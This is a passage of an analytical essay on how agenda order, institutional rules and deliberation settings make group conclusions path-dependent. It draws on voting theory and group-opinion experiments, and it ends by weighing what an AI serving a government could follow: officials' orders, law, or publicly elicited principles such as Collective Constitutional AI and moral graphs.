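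An agenda-setter can do much more harm when the options are ways of dividing money than when there are only three options. Suppose our three ministers are dividing 90 million between their departments, and each wants as much as possible for their own. They start with equal shares. The agenda-setter then proposes a series of changes, and the ministers vote honestly on each.

| Vote | Finance | Environment | Housing | In favour |
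|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 | Finance, Environment |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 10 | Finance, Housing |
| 3 | 88 | 2 | 0 | Finance, Environment |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Environment, Housing |

After three votes, each won by a majority, the finance minister has nearly everything. If the agenda-setter would rather save money, a fourth majority vote leaves 86 million unspent and every department far worse off than at the start.

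The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that this is close to the normal case. In his model, a policy is a point in a space with two or more dimensions, such as spending on barriers and spending on relocation, and each voter prefers points closer to their favourite. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), he proved that if no point can survive a majority vote against every other, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. A point that beats all the rest exists only if the voters balance one another almost perfectly, for example with one voter in the middle and the others in pairs on exactly opposite sides. According to *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, a cycle covers the whole space if this symmetry fails "in even the slightest degree".

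Three years later, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) dropped the assumption about distance. It assumed little more than that people's preferences vary continuously and that no two people have the same preferences in any small region. Under those conditions, an agenda-setter can generally reach almost any point, including points that everyone likes less than some alternative.

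Political scientists disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Feld, Grofman and Miller accept the theorem but argue that it is much easier for an agenda-setter to move a group towards the centre than away from it. They measure this with the "yolk". A median line has no more than half the voters strictly on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every such line. If voters prefer proposals nearer their own positions, a winning proposal can be further from the centre of the yolk than the proposal it defeats, but only by up to twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1, an agenda-setter would need at least ten votes to move a group from the centre to a point 20 units away, and someone would presumably question the process before the tenth. Feld and colleagues therefore expect plausible agendas to end near the middle. This is reassuring about large legislatures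 with many shades of opinion, but less so about three ministers who want very different things, because their yolk is large and a few votes can move them far from the centre.

### Rules that hold a result in place

Real legislatures pass similar budgets year after year, and in 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why they are so stable if majorities can overturn anything. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle had already offered an answer. Legislatures divide their work among committees with set jurisdictions and limit the amendments other members can propose. Together with members' preferences, these arrangements can produce what he called a structure-induced equilibrium, a result that survives because the rules keep out the proposals that would defeat it. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* describes this as the best-known reply to the instability theorems.

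For example, ministers might be deciding how many millions to spend on a barrier and how many on relocation. Each minister has a favourite pair of amounts and prefers whichever budget is closest to that pair, measured by straight-line distance.

| | Barrier | Relocation | Total | Barrier minus relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Environment | 10 | 50 | 60 | −40 |
| Housing | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
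| Middle value | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 |

Suppose one committee proposes the barrier budget, another proposes the relocation budget, and nobody may change both at once. The cabinet then settles on the middle value for each, spending 30 on the barrier and 20 on relocation. Finance and Housing would both prefer 40 and 10, but they can't get that result because two ministers oppose raising the barrier budget on its own, and two oppose cutting the relocation budget on its own.

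The committees could instead have different jurisdictions, with one proposing the total and the other proposing how much more the barrier should get than relocation. The middle values would then be 60 and 30, so the cabinet would spend 45 on the barrier and 15 on relocation. This budget would be just as stable as the last one, and nobody would have changed their mind.

Each cabinet's budget depends partly on its committees, but an adviser who saw the same budget every time for twenty years might well take it for a settled preference. Iversen and Goplerud (2018) report that most formal models of politics with several dimensions still rely on existing institutions to predict outcomes. They also note that dividing any fixed sum among several groups is a problem with several dimensions, which includes nearly all economic policy. So for much of what governments do, knowing what every member wants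 may not be enough to predict what the government will decide.

The rules change too. In the US House of Representatives, the share of rules for debating bills that restricted amendments rose from about 15% in the late 1970s to about 70% by the early 1990s. Scholars have explained these restrictions as ways to avoid cycles, to protect bargains between committees, or to reward committees that study their subjects. Riker argued that members who can foresee what a rule will produce have the same reasons to disagree about the rule as about the result, so the instability may just move from results to rules. Rules do usually last longer than budgets, and members often can't foresee what a rule will produce. But it would be odd to describe a result as what the group wants on reflection when it depends on a division of committee work that nobody chose for that purpose.

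Fiorina and Shepsle, in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, denied that the lack of a stable majority choice makes politics impossible to study. That is surely right, but predicting what a group will do is easier than extrapolating its values. An adviser can treat the cabinet's committees as given when predicting its decisions, but has to decide whether the committees are part of the cabinet's values or obstruct them when extrapolating those values.

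### Is a person any better off?

List thinks the problem is "particularly serious at a collective level", because a person can try to repair her own dispositions, while a group can be path-dependent even if none of its members' dispositions need repair. This is the best argument that order matters more for groups than for individuals, but it compares a group with a perfectly rational person, and the people whose values would be extrapolated are not perfectly rational.

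List describes a man who accepts five claims when he considers them separately. He believes that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this freedom would make compulsory national service unjustifiable. He also believes that national service reduces crime among the young, that it is justifiable if it does so, and that it is justifiable. If he starts with the claims about freedom, he validly infers that national service is unjustifiable. If he starts with the claims about crime, he validly infers that national service is justifiable, and then that young people should not be free to plan their own lives.

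Gold and List use the same model to explain framing effects, in which people's choices depend on the wording of the options. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the description mentioned lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but when it mentioned deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Gold and List suggest that many people are disposed to accept two principles, that we shouldn't risk saving nobody and that we shouldn't condemn anybody to certain death. In their account, the description determines which principle comes to mind first, and people choose by that principle.

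They note that a framing effect needs both conflicting dispositions and a description that actually leads people to consider them in a different order. Whether a description does this is a question for psychology. The experiment also gave the two descriptions to different people, so it didn't show anyone contradicting themselves. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic did find such contradictions in a study of gambling. They offered people a choice between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, with the same average value. Among casino customers who chose the likely prize, 81% still put a higher price on the other bet.

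Extrapolation is meant to remove mistakes like these, but removing a contradiction means giving up one of the claims that produced it, and the man with views about national service may give up a different claim depending on which he examines first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that the problem isn't limited to contradictions. A robot might have its goal written in one place in its code, so that we could make it more intelligent without changing the goal. People's values aren't stored separately in this way. They are a disordered mix of feelings, habits and beliefs, which idealisation is supposed to make coherent, and there is no independent answer to check the result against.

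Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but once she has read it, she will think it showed her something true. She would therefore endorse her own values whether or not she had read it. Even if she read all the same books in either case, her final values might depend on the order. A book about the suffering of strangers might not move her if she had already read the novel, but if she read that book first, she might find the novel merely clever. She could be perfectly consistent either way. List's theorem doesn't apply to her, because it assumes a person's dispositions stay fixed, and hers change as she reads.

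### Comparing the spread

To find out whether groups really are more path-dependent, we need to measure people and groups in the same way. One method is to imagine rerunning the same deliberation many times, from the same starting views and with the same information available, while the accidents vary. These might include the order of the questions, who speaks first, and which argument each person happens to meet first. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of reruns that end in each conclusion, then the chance that two reruns picked at random will disagree is

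D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

D is zero if every rerun reaches the same conclusion. If the conclusions are amounts of money, the average gap between two reruns is more informative than D, since a difference between 30 and 31 million hardly matters. Both measures are narrower than what Yudkowsky calls spread, which also includes uncertainty about events in the outside world.

If the flood-barrier cabinet chooses its order of discussion by lot, it reaches each of its three sets of conclusions a third of the time, so D is 2/3. D is 4/9 for the barrier decision alone, because the cabinet builds the barrier in a third of the reruns. D is zero for a person whose dispositions are complete, consistent and fixed.

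D depends on what we allow to vary. If we vary only the accidents, D is zero for a cabinet that always takes its premises first, and for one whose committees always settle on the same budget, although a different order or different committees would have changed the result. A fair comparison therefore has to vary the rules too, at least among rules that the group could reasonably have had. A low score doesn't show that the conclusion is a good one, since a dictator who never reconsiders anything also scores zero.

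In a group, chance influences on separate members can cancel out, an advantage that List's model leaves out. Suppose people hear one argument for a barrier and one against it. A person who hears the argument in favour first supports the barrier 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a person who hears it second. We toss a coin for the order, then take a majority vote among 101 such people.

| | Chance of supporting the barrier | Chance that two reruns disagree |
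|---|---|---|
| One person | 60% | 48% |
| Majority of 101, with a separate coin toss for each | 98% | 4% |
| Majority of 101, with one coin toss for everybody | 51% | 50% |

When a separate toss sets the order for each member, the group is far steadier than any of its members. This depends a good deal on the group's size, since a cabinet of three would still reach different conclusions in 46% of pairs of reruns. When a single toss sets the order for everyone, the group loses this advantage and is much more sensitive to the order than a person is. Hearing the argument against the barrier first lowers one person's chance of supporting it from 80% to 40%, but lowers the chance of majority support from nearly 100% to 2%.

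Cancelling accidents also doesn't stop majorities from contradicting one another. If a legislature of 300 split in the same proportions as the cabinet, its agenda would still determine whether it chose to build, even if no member's views changed between reruns.

Whether a group is more path-dependent than a person therefore depends on how large it is, whether its majorities are consistent, and how many chance influences its members share. Voters who make up their minds at home share fewer of these influences, so they are closer to the case of separate coin tosses. Members of a parliament all hear the same opening speech, though some will already have read different newspapers.

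## How far do real groups' conclusions depend on the path they took?

Nobody can restart a real parliament from the same position to see whether it would reach a different conclusion. But researchers can put the same questions to several similar groups, keep the groups apart, and compare their conclusions.

### Songs and party lines

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with pop music. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where each person also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the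 same songs and no downloads.

They then measured how much a song's share of the downloads differed between worlds. The average gap was larger between worlds than between random halves of the visitors who had chosen without seeing others' downloads. It was larger still in a second experiment, which listed the most popular songs first and so made other people's choices harder to ignore. Songs that did well among people choosing alone rarely did badly in any world, and songs that did badly among them rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

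So people's own tastes limited the possible outcomes, and much of the remaining variation came from early luck. The effect of luck may have been fading, because a later reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that the eight worlds were slowly converging on the choices people made alone. The participants were also only choosing songs, which didn't commit them to anything.

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same design to test whether Democrats could favor a position in one run and Republicans could favor it in another. They asked 2,271 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, whether they agreed with 20 statements about unfamiliar issues such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Participants were divided into ten worlds of about 230 people each. In eight worlds, people could see which party's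 members had been more likely to agree so far. In the other two, they couldn't see this, and the parties did not differ significantly on any issue.

In the eight worlds with party information, the parties disagreed much more, but they didn't take the same sides in every world. For example, in one world most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds it was the other way round. If we pick two of the eight worlds and one statement at random, there is a 49% chance that the party keener on the statement differs between the two worlds, which is about what we would expect if a coin toss had decided which side each party took.

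Macy and colleagues also report that 13 of the 20 issues changed sides between worlds. This count presumably leaves out small differences, because if only 13 issues had changed sides, the overall figure could not have exceeded 37%. Even an issue that splits the eight worlds four against four produces disagreement in only 16 of the 28 pairs of worlds.

The first people to answer strongly influenced those who followed. The gap between the parties among the first ten people predicted the gap among everyone after them, with a correlation of 0.67. The views of people who answered without party information predicted that later gap much less well, with a correlation of 0.18.

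A simple model helps explain this. In the worlds with party information, people sided with the previous majority of their own party 62% of the time. If each newcomer has a 62% chance of adding one to the leading party's lead and a 38% chance of taking one away, the chance that a lead of one ever disappears is 0.38/0.62, or about 61%. A lead of ten has to fall by one ten times, so the chance that it ever disappears is about 0.61^10, which is below 1%. Everyone who arrives later is therefore affected by the same early accident, as in the example where a single coin toss set the order of arguments for all 101 voters.

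In a second experiment, 2,310 people played a game with a $100 prize for predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. Players with party information had to choose a likely reason for their party's position and make their prediction before giving their own opinions. The results still varied between worlds, but less. The views of people who answered without party information now predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten answers did (0.42). Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks shifted attention from what others had said to the statements themselves. If they are right, asking people for reasons can make a group less path-dependent, which is encouraging for value extrapolation. But the tasks also separated seeing the party information from giving an opinion, and that separation alone could have weakened the information's influence.

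These experiments also show the risk of inferring a group's values from its opinions. In two of the worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to reject the claim that life will be better in a hundred years, but in a third they tended to accept it. Of the 190 possible pairs of statements, 129 were significantly correlated in at least one world, but on average the pattern of correlations in one world explained only 3% of the variation in another. An analyst with data from a single world could easily have invented a philosophy that tied a party's positions together, but it would not have fit the party's positions in another world.

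Macy and colleagues designed the experiment to make such cascades likely. They chose issues on which people had few settled views, coloured the statements red or blue, and asked people to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". They showed which party was ahead but not by how much, so that a few dissenters would not visibly weaken the signal. They accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on subjects such as reproductive rights. Their results therefore apply best to new issues, which people have not yet had much chance to connect with what they already care about.

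### Talking to people who agree

The participants in these experiments could see other people's choices but never talked to one another. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), 63 citizens of Colorado met face to face in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

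This is an example of group polarisation, in which discussion tends to push a group's members further in the direction they already leaned. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, called it a "striking empirical regularity". One common explanation is that like-minded people mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that they want each other's approval.

A group can polarise without its conclusions depending on the path it took. A group of Boulder liberals, for example, might become more liberal every time its discussion was rerun. Groups in the two cities started with different views and moved further apart, so the experiment doesn't show that one group could have reached opposite conclusions. It does suggest that a population's conclusions may depend on who talks to whom.

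Suppose half a town's residents rate a proposed bypass 4 out of 10 and the other half rate it 7. If the halves meet separately and each becomes one point more extreme, their ratings become 3 and 8. If they meet together and each half moves one point towards the other, the ratings become 5 and 6. The average is 5.5 in both cases, but a rule requiring everyone to rate the bypass at least 5 would approve it only after the joint meeting. CEV involves the same choice, because an AI that extrapolates people who have "grown up farther together" has to decide which people to put together.

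### Talking to a random sample

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which is probably the closest thing to value extrapolation that anyone has tried on real publics. It is meant to measure what people would think if they knew more and had thought about it longer, rather than what they think now, as an ordinary poll does. The organisers invite a random sample of the public, who would not normally meet, for a weekend and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and fill in the same questionnaire before and after.

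Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, analysed 21 of these polls from several countries, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each issue a group discussed as a separate case, they checked 2,601 cases for three problems that critics of group discussion expect. They put all attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Possible problem | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average change |
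|---|---|---|
| The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | 0.022 in the opposite direction |
| Members' views became more alike | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| The group moved towards the initial views of its men, or of its richer or better-educated members | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the measure | At most 0.015 in either direction |

None of these changes is large, and on average the groups moved slightly away from the extremes. Individual participants did change their minds, though. The average participant moved by 0.20, nearly a full step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

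The setting probably explains much of the contrast with Colorado. The organisers of deliberative polls assign people to groups at random, so members hear from people who disagree with them. They don't ask the groups to reach a decision, and they discourage shows of hands and other public declarations of support. Fishkin is one of the paper's authors, so it is useful that Sunstein (2000), who did much to publicise group polarisation, accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise. Sunstein attributed this to the distinctive setting, in which participants receive materials on each issue.

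But these averages don't show whether groups that discussed the same issue reached similar views. Groups formed at random start with similar average views. If half had become more favourable to a policy and half less favourable, about 50% would have polarised, which is close to what Luskin and colleagues found. Most of the shifts they measured were small, which limits how far apart the groups can have moved. A direct test would compare the gaps between the groups' averages before and after the discussion.

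Luskin and colleagues also assume that each person has a "full-consideration" attitude, similar to that of Railton's idealised self, which they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and that good discussion brings people closer to it. They point out that their argument requires only that this attitude exists, since nobody can observe it. But if people's conclusions depend on the order in which they learn things, one person could have several full-consideration attitudes, and moving closer to one might mean moving away from another.

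### Changing the order of the issues

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports on a deliberative poll that included a test of whether order mattered. The poll asked 132 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights from the regional airport, and whether the towns should share some of the property taxes they collected from new businesses.

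The researchers formed 16 small groups at random. Half discussed the airport on Saturday morning and taxes in the afternoon, and the other half did the reverse. On Sunday everyone returned to both questions. Participants gave their views in a telephone interview weeks or months beforehand, again after the first session, and again at the end. The scores in the table run from −1 to 1.

| Question | Group | Before | After first session | At the end |
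|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for voluntary or state-encouraged tax sharing over local control | Taxes first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| | Airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Support for expanding flights over ending them | Taxes first | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| | Airport first | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

On taxes, the two halves reached nearly the same position by different paths. After the first session they were 0.25 apart, because only one half had discussed the question. By the end they were 0.02 apart, and they agreed on which option would beat every other in a majority vote. At the start, that option was for the state to offer towns incentives to share. Each half switched to a voluntary agreement between towns while discussing taxes, so if the poll had ended at lunchtime on Saturday, the two halves would have favoured different policies.

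The final gap on the airport is larger, at 0.19, but the halves were already 0.08 apart before the weekend, so the changes in their views differ by only 0.11. Farrar and colleagues didn't test this difference, but their standard errors imply that chance would typically produce one about that large. The same is true of taxes, where the changes differ by about 0.10. With only 132 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed an order effect of 0.1 or even 0.2.

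It was also an easy test for the group. List's theorem concerns connected questions, where earlier decisions bind later ones. An opinion about flights doesn't commit anyone to a view on property taxes, the participants made no binding decisions, and they discussed both questions again before the final questionnaire. A cabinet that votes to rule out new taxes in March and discusses hospitals in June has none of these advantages. Revisiting earlier questions before settling anything might help such a cabinet too, although its majority votes could still contradict one another.

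### Preferences that line up

Discussion could also reduce path-dependence by changing the pattern of disagreement. Majority preferences can't form a cycle in Black's ideal case, where everyone's rankings are single-peaked, meaning they fit the same line of options. The tax options in New Haven form a natural line, from local control through voluntary sharing and state incentives to compulsory sharing. Someone who ranks compulsory sharing first and local control second doesn't fit, because those are the two ends of the line.

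Real groups almost never fit perfectly, so Farrar and colleagues looked for the line that fitted the most people's rankings and recorded the share of people it fitted. Over the whole poll, this share rose from 52% to 80% on taxes, but only from 77% to 81% on the airport.

The airport's higher starting figure means less than it seems to, because rankings of three options often fit a line by chance. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and four of those fit any given line, so random rankings would score about 67%. With four options, only eight of the 24 rankings fit, or 33%. The tax rankings therefore started and finished well above chance, while the airport rankings were never far above it.

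The two orders of discussion help to show what caused the rise.

| Group | Tax rankings that fit a line: before | After first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes first | 47% | 78% | 76% |
| Airport first | 56% | 63% | 84% |

In each half, most of the rise came in the period when that half discussed taxes. The briefing materials alone can't explain this, because everyone had received them before the weekend. Discussion had less effect on views about the airport, perhaps because people had already thought about it. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles about expanding the airport and mentioned tax sharing only seven times.

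List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, found the same tendency when they compared preferences before and after deliberative polls. Rankings came closer to single-peaked, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. The change was not just a side effect of people coming to want the same thing. Farrar and colleagues note that an earlier version of the study suggested such agreement tends to fall.

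These findings support List's hope that members of a group can reach structural agreement. They make it more likely that one option would beat every other in pairwise majority votes. If people vote honestly, that option wins whatever order the votes are held in.

However, it matters where the shared line comes from. Farrar and colleagues suggest that participants may work it out, together or independently, or may adopt the ordering that political elites use. If they adopt it, a different briefing booklet might teach them a different line, for example by presenting tax sharing as a question of fairness between rich and poor towns instead of how much power the state should have. In New Haven the best-fitting line was the same before and after the discussions, so the organisers didn't invent it, though they may have taught it to more people.

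Options for a single tax are also easier to place on one line than options for a whole budget. Members may understand every budget option perfectly and still have no way to place them all on one line.

### Order effects in one person

The order of questions affects individuals too, so none of this shows that groups are worse. The best-known evidence comes from a 2012 study of moral judgements by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. People who consider the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who consider the diversion first.

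The order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and people outside universities. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had expected that philosophers might resist the effect, since many of them have known these cases for years. The order even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means.

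In a follow-up study published in 2015, some participants were told to take extra time and consider other versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion about it, were affected too. This casts some doubt on the idea that people will reach the same values if they think for longer, although a short delay in a survey is far shorter than the years of reflection that Yudkowsky had in mind.

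People may reasonably let what they learn from the first case influence their judgement of the second. But people who meet the cases in the other order learn a different lesson, and we would still need a reason to prefer one lesson to the other.

These experiments are more directly about values than any of the group studies. Salganik and colleagues studied tastes, and Macy and colleagues studied opinions, though a few of their statements, such as those on obedience and group loyalty, come close to values. Participants in the Colorado groups and the deliberative polls discussed policies, and learning new facts can change people's views on a policy without changing their values. In New Haven, for instance, the share of correct answers to factual questions about tax sharing rose from 25% to 60%.

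### Comparing people with groups

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, changing the description lowered the share of people who chose the certain result by 50 percentage points, so at least half of the people must have been influenced by the description. If a coin toss decided which description each person read, someone influenced in this way would choose differently in half of all pairs of reruns. Averaged over everybody, the chance that a person's choices differ between two reruns would be at least 25%. Macy and colleagues' figure for whole worlds was 49%, but the two figures may not be directly comparable.

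But these numbers don't show that groups are twice as unstable as people. The 25% is a minimum, the two studies asked about different things, and both used questions on which the researchers expected people to be easily swayed. None of these experiments with people gave the same task to individuals and to groups and compared how much each varied. Salganik and Macy did have some people answer alone, but they grouped these people into crowds without social influence, to compare with crowds that had it.

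A better experiment would present the trolley cases to several hundred individuals and several hundred small groups, with the order of the cases chosen at random for each. Some groups would hear the cases together, and in others each member would first consider them alone in a separate random order. If the groups' answers depended less on order in the second arrangement, that would suggest the effects of the different orders members saw were cancelling out. The experiment would also need to vary the rules for reaching a group answer.

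Such experiments on people have to compare different individuals, since nobody can forget the first case and start again, but researchers can restart a language model repeatedly. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had populations of language-model agents play a game in which pairs of agents tried to choose the same name from a list. The agents knew only about their own recent games, but whole populations settled on a single name. Some names became the shared name more often than others, even when agents tested individually showed no preference between them. Here, interaction made some outcomes more predictable than the agents' separate choices would suggest.

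Choosing a name is a coordination problem, and any name works if everyone uses it. Shen and colleagues came closer to the comparison needed here, because they gave single agents and teams the same tasks, which were harder than choosing a name. But they measured the proposals' scores, and two proposals with the same score can recommend very different things.

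## What could an AI that serves a government or a public be given to follow?

Suppose a government wants an AI system to help run its flood agency from next year. The system will make thousands of small decisions long before anyone has extrapolated the cabinet's values, so its developers have to give it something else to follow. The table lists five candidates and, for each, some accidents that could change the AI's decisions.

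| Candidate | What the AI would follow | Accidents that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Orders from officials with authority over the matter | Who holds office, and who gives an order first |
| Law | The constitution, statutes and court decisions | The order in which legislatures and courts acted |
| Elicited values | Principles collected from a sample of the public | Who takes part, and how organisers edit the answers |
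| Mediated statements | Statements that an AI drafts and a group endorses | Which drafts the group sees, and what it discusses first |
| Simulated deliberation | Conclusions of AI agents that imitate citizens | The choice of model and the wording of the question |

### Instructions from officials

The simplest arrangement is for the AI to obey officials. If the head of an agency asks it to inspect a city's pumps, it doesn't need to work out what the government wants, and somebody is answerable for the order. Elections also cause little confusion, because the AI then takes its orders from the new minister. A system that infers values from past decisions may instead treat the new government's policies as mistakes.

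Officials may give the AI conflicting orders. Suppose the environment minister orders it to plan the relocation of a town, and the finance minister orders it to spend nothing on relocation. Each minister has the authority to give their order. If the AI always obeys the first order, or always the latest, what happens to the town depends on which minister gave their order first. The AI could refer the conflict to the prime minister, as a good civil servant would. But in a coalition, the prime minister may be unable to overrule a minister from another party without bringing down the government.

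Knowing whom to obey is harder still when people dispute who the government is. In 2020, rival boards of Venezuela's central bank gave the Bank of England conflicting instructions about more than $1 billion of Venezuelan gold. Nicolás Maduro had appointed one board and Juan Guaidó the other, and both claimed to be president. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that British courts had to accept the British government's recognition of Guaidó. The Bank could leave the gold in its vault until a court decided. An AI that runs a country's ministries might have no such court to wait for, and if it stopped work, hospitals and pensioners would suffer.

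Even undisputed orders can be bad. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI perfectly aligned with its organisation's intentions can still cause harm if the organisation's goals conflict with other people's. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* adds that people in military, political and financial chains of command sometimes use their discretion to disobey, and that society's safety depends on this. An AI that carried out every properly authorised order would remove that protection. So the AI needs some limit on which orders it follows, and the law is an obvious place to find one.

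### The law

The case for having an AI follow the law is that lawmaking is already a widely accepted way for democracies to collect people's values, combine them and keep the result up to date. Voters can replace legislators, the text of the law is public, and courts apply it to cases that nobody foresaw and explain their reasons. Nobody would have to invent a new rule for combining values or persuade the public to trust it.

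Lawyers also have rules for resolving contradictions. A constitution overrides a statute, a specific provision usually overrides a general one, and a later statute usually overrides an earlier one. This last rule makes the law depend on the order in which a legislature acted. Suppose a 1990 statute requires the agency to protect a town with a barrier, and a 2010 statute forbids building on the wetland where the barrier would have to stand. The agency can't build, but it would have to if the legislature had passed the two statutes in the opposite order. Order also matters in courts that follow precedent, though they favour the earlier decision, as in List's model.

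A law can also stay in force after support for it has gone. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than fifteen years after 2009, although majorities in polls regularly supported raising it. Congress has to pass a new law to raise the wage. If Congress had linked the wage to prices, it would have risen with them unless Congress passed a law to stop it. An AI that read the statute as a record of what Americans value would infer that they cared less and less about low-paid workers as prices rose.

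Many statutes are also compromises, and some laws reflect little more than history. Britain and France drive on different sides of the road, but this isn't evidence that their people have different values.

These problems matter less if the law only limits what the AI may do. A statute may require the agency to consult residents before it relocates them, and the AI can comply without deciding what the legislature valued. Statutes much less often settle whether relocation is a good idea. An AI guided only by the law would have no reason to prefer one lawful plan to another.

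### Principles chosen by the public

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model to judge and revise its own answers by a written list of principles, which the company's staff had originally written. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers chose the proposals with enough support, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result.

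Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and Anthropic kept only the statements that reached a threshold of support in both. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group has 69% support overall, but it would fail because too few people in the smaller group support it.

Huang and colleagues report that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a promising sign for more democratic alignment, but objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Requiring support in both groups answers part of the objection, but doesn't help a minority too small to form its own group.

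Participants voted on each statement separately, so the accepted principles could contradict one another even if each participant's votes were consistent, as happened with the cabinet's majorities. Most principles for chatbots are too vague to contradict one another outright, but they can still conflict in particular cases. A model can usually follow both "be honest" and "be kind", but when someone asks for its opinion of a bad poem, it has to prioritize one.

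A model may not follow the principles it was trained on. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. It found that they followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do, even though principles about what to do matched people's preferences more closely.

The constitution also depends on choices that participants didn't make. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that "a public", "value" and "preference" are contested ideas, and that organisers should define the relevant public explicitly. Someone has to set the threshold and decide which statements mean the same thing. One constitution from one sample can't show how much these choices mattered. To find out, researchers could give a second sample to a second team of editors and compare the two lists.

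### Values with reasons attached

A vote for a principle doesn't show why the voter supports it. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested a method meant to capture some of these reasons. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in that situation and turned each answer into a short description of a value. Participants then read stories about a person who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.

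The researchers combined these answers into a "moral graph". Each value is a point, and an arrow leads from one value to another if enough participants thought the second was wiser in that situation. An AI can follow the arrows to the values that people considered wisest. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

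This is closer to value extrapolation than a vote on principles is, because it asks which changes of mind would be improvements. But it shares extrapolation's weaknesses. People compare two values at a time, so the arrows could form a circle. The comparisons may also depend on the stories. After reading the novel that changed her, Carlsmith's altruist would have drawn the arrow from altruism to egoism, and a different novel could have led her to draw it the other way.

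*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the approach from chatbots to institutions. Edelman and colleagues argue that values get lost as information passes through organisations. For example, a person's wish for friendship becomes "engagement" on a social network, then daily active users in a company report, and finally quarterly revenue. They blame this partly on representing values as preferences, which record what people choose but not why. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, their rankings make this look like a difference in taste, although each group has arguments that the other could answer.

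They are equally critical of representing values as ordinary text, as Constitutional AI does, because political slogans can take the place of values. They propose instead "thick models of value", which would record how values support one another and distinguish values from addictions, fads and social pressure. They also argue that correcting preferences that rest on ignorance requires deciding what counts as full information, which the preferences themselves can't settle. This problem applies directly to Railton's ideal adviser.

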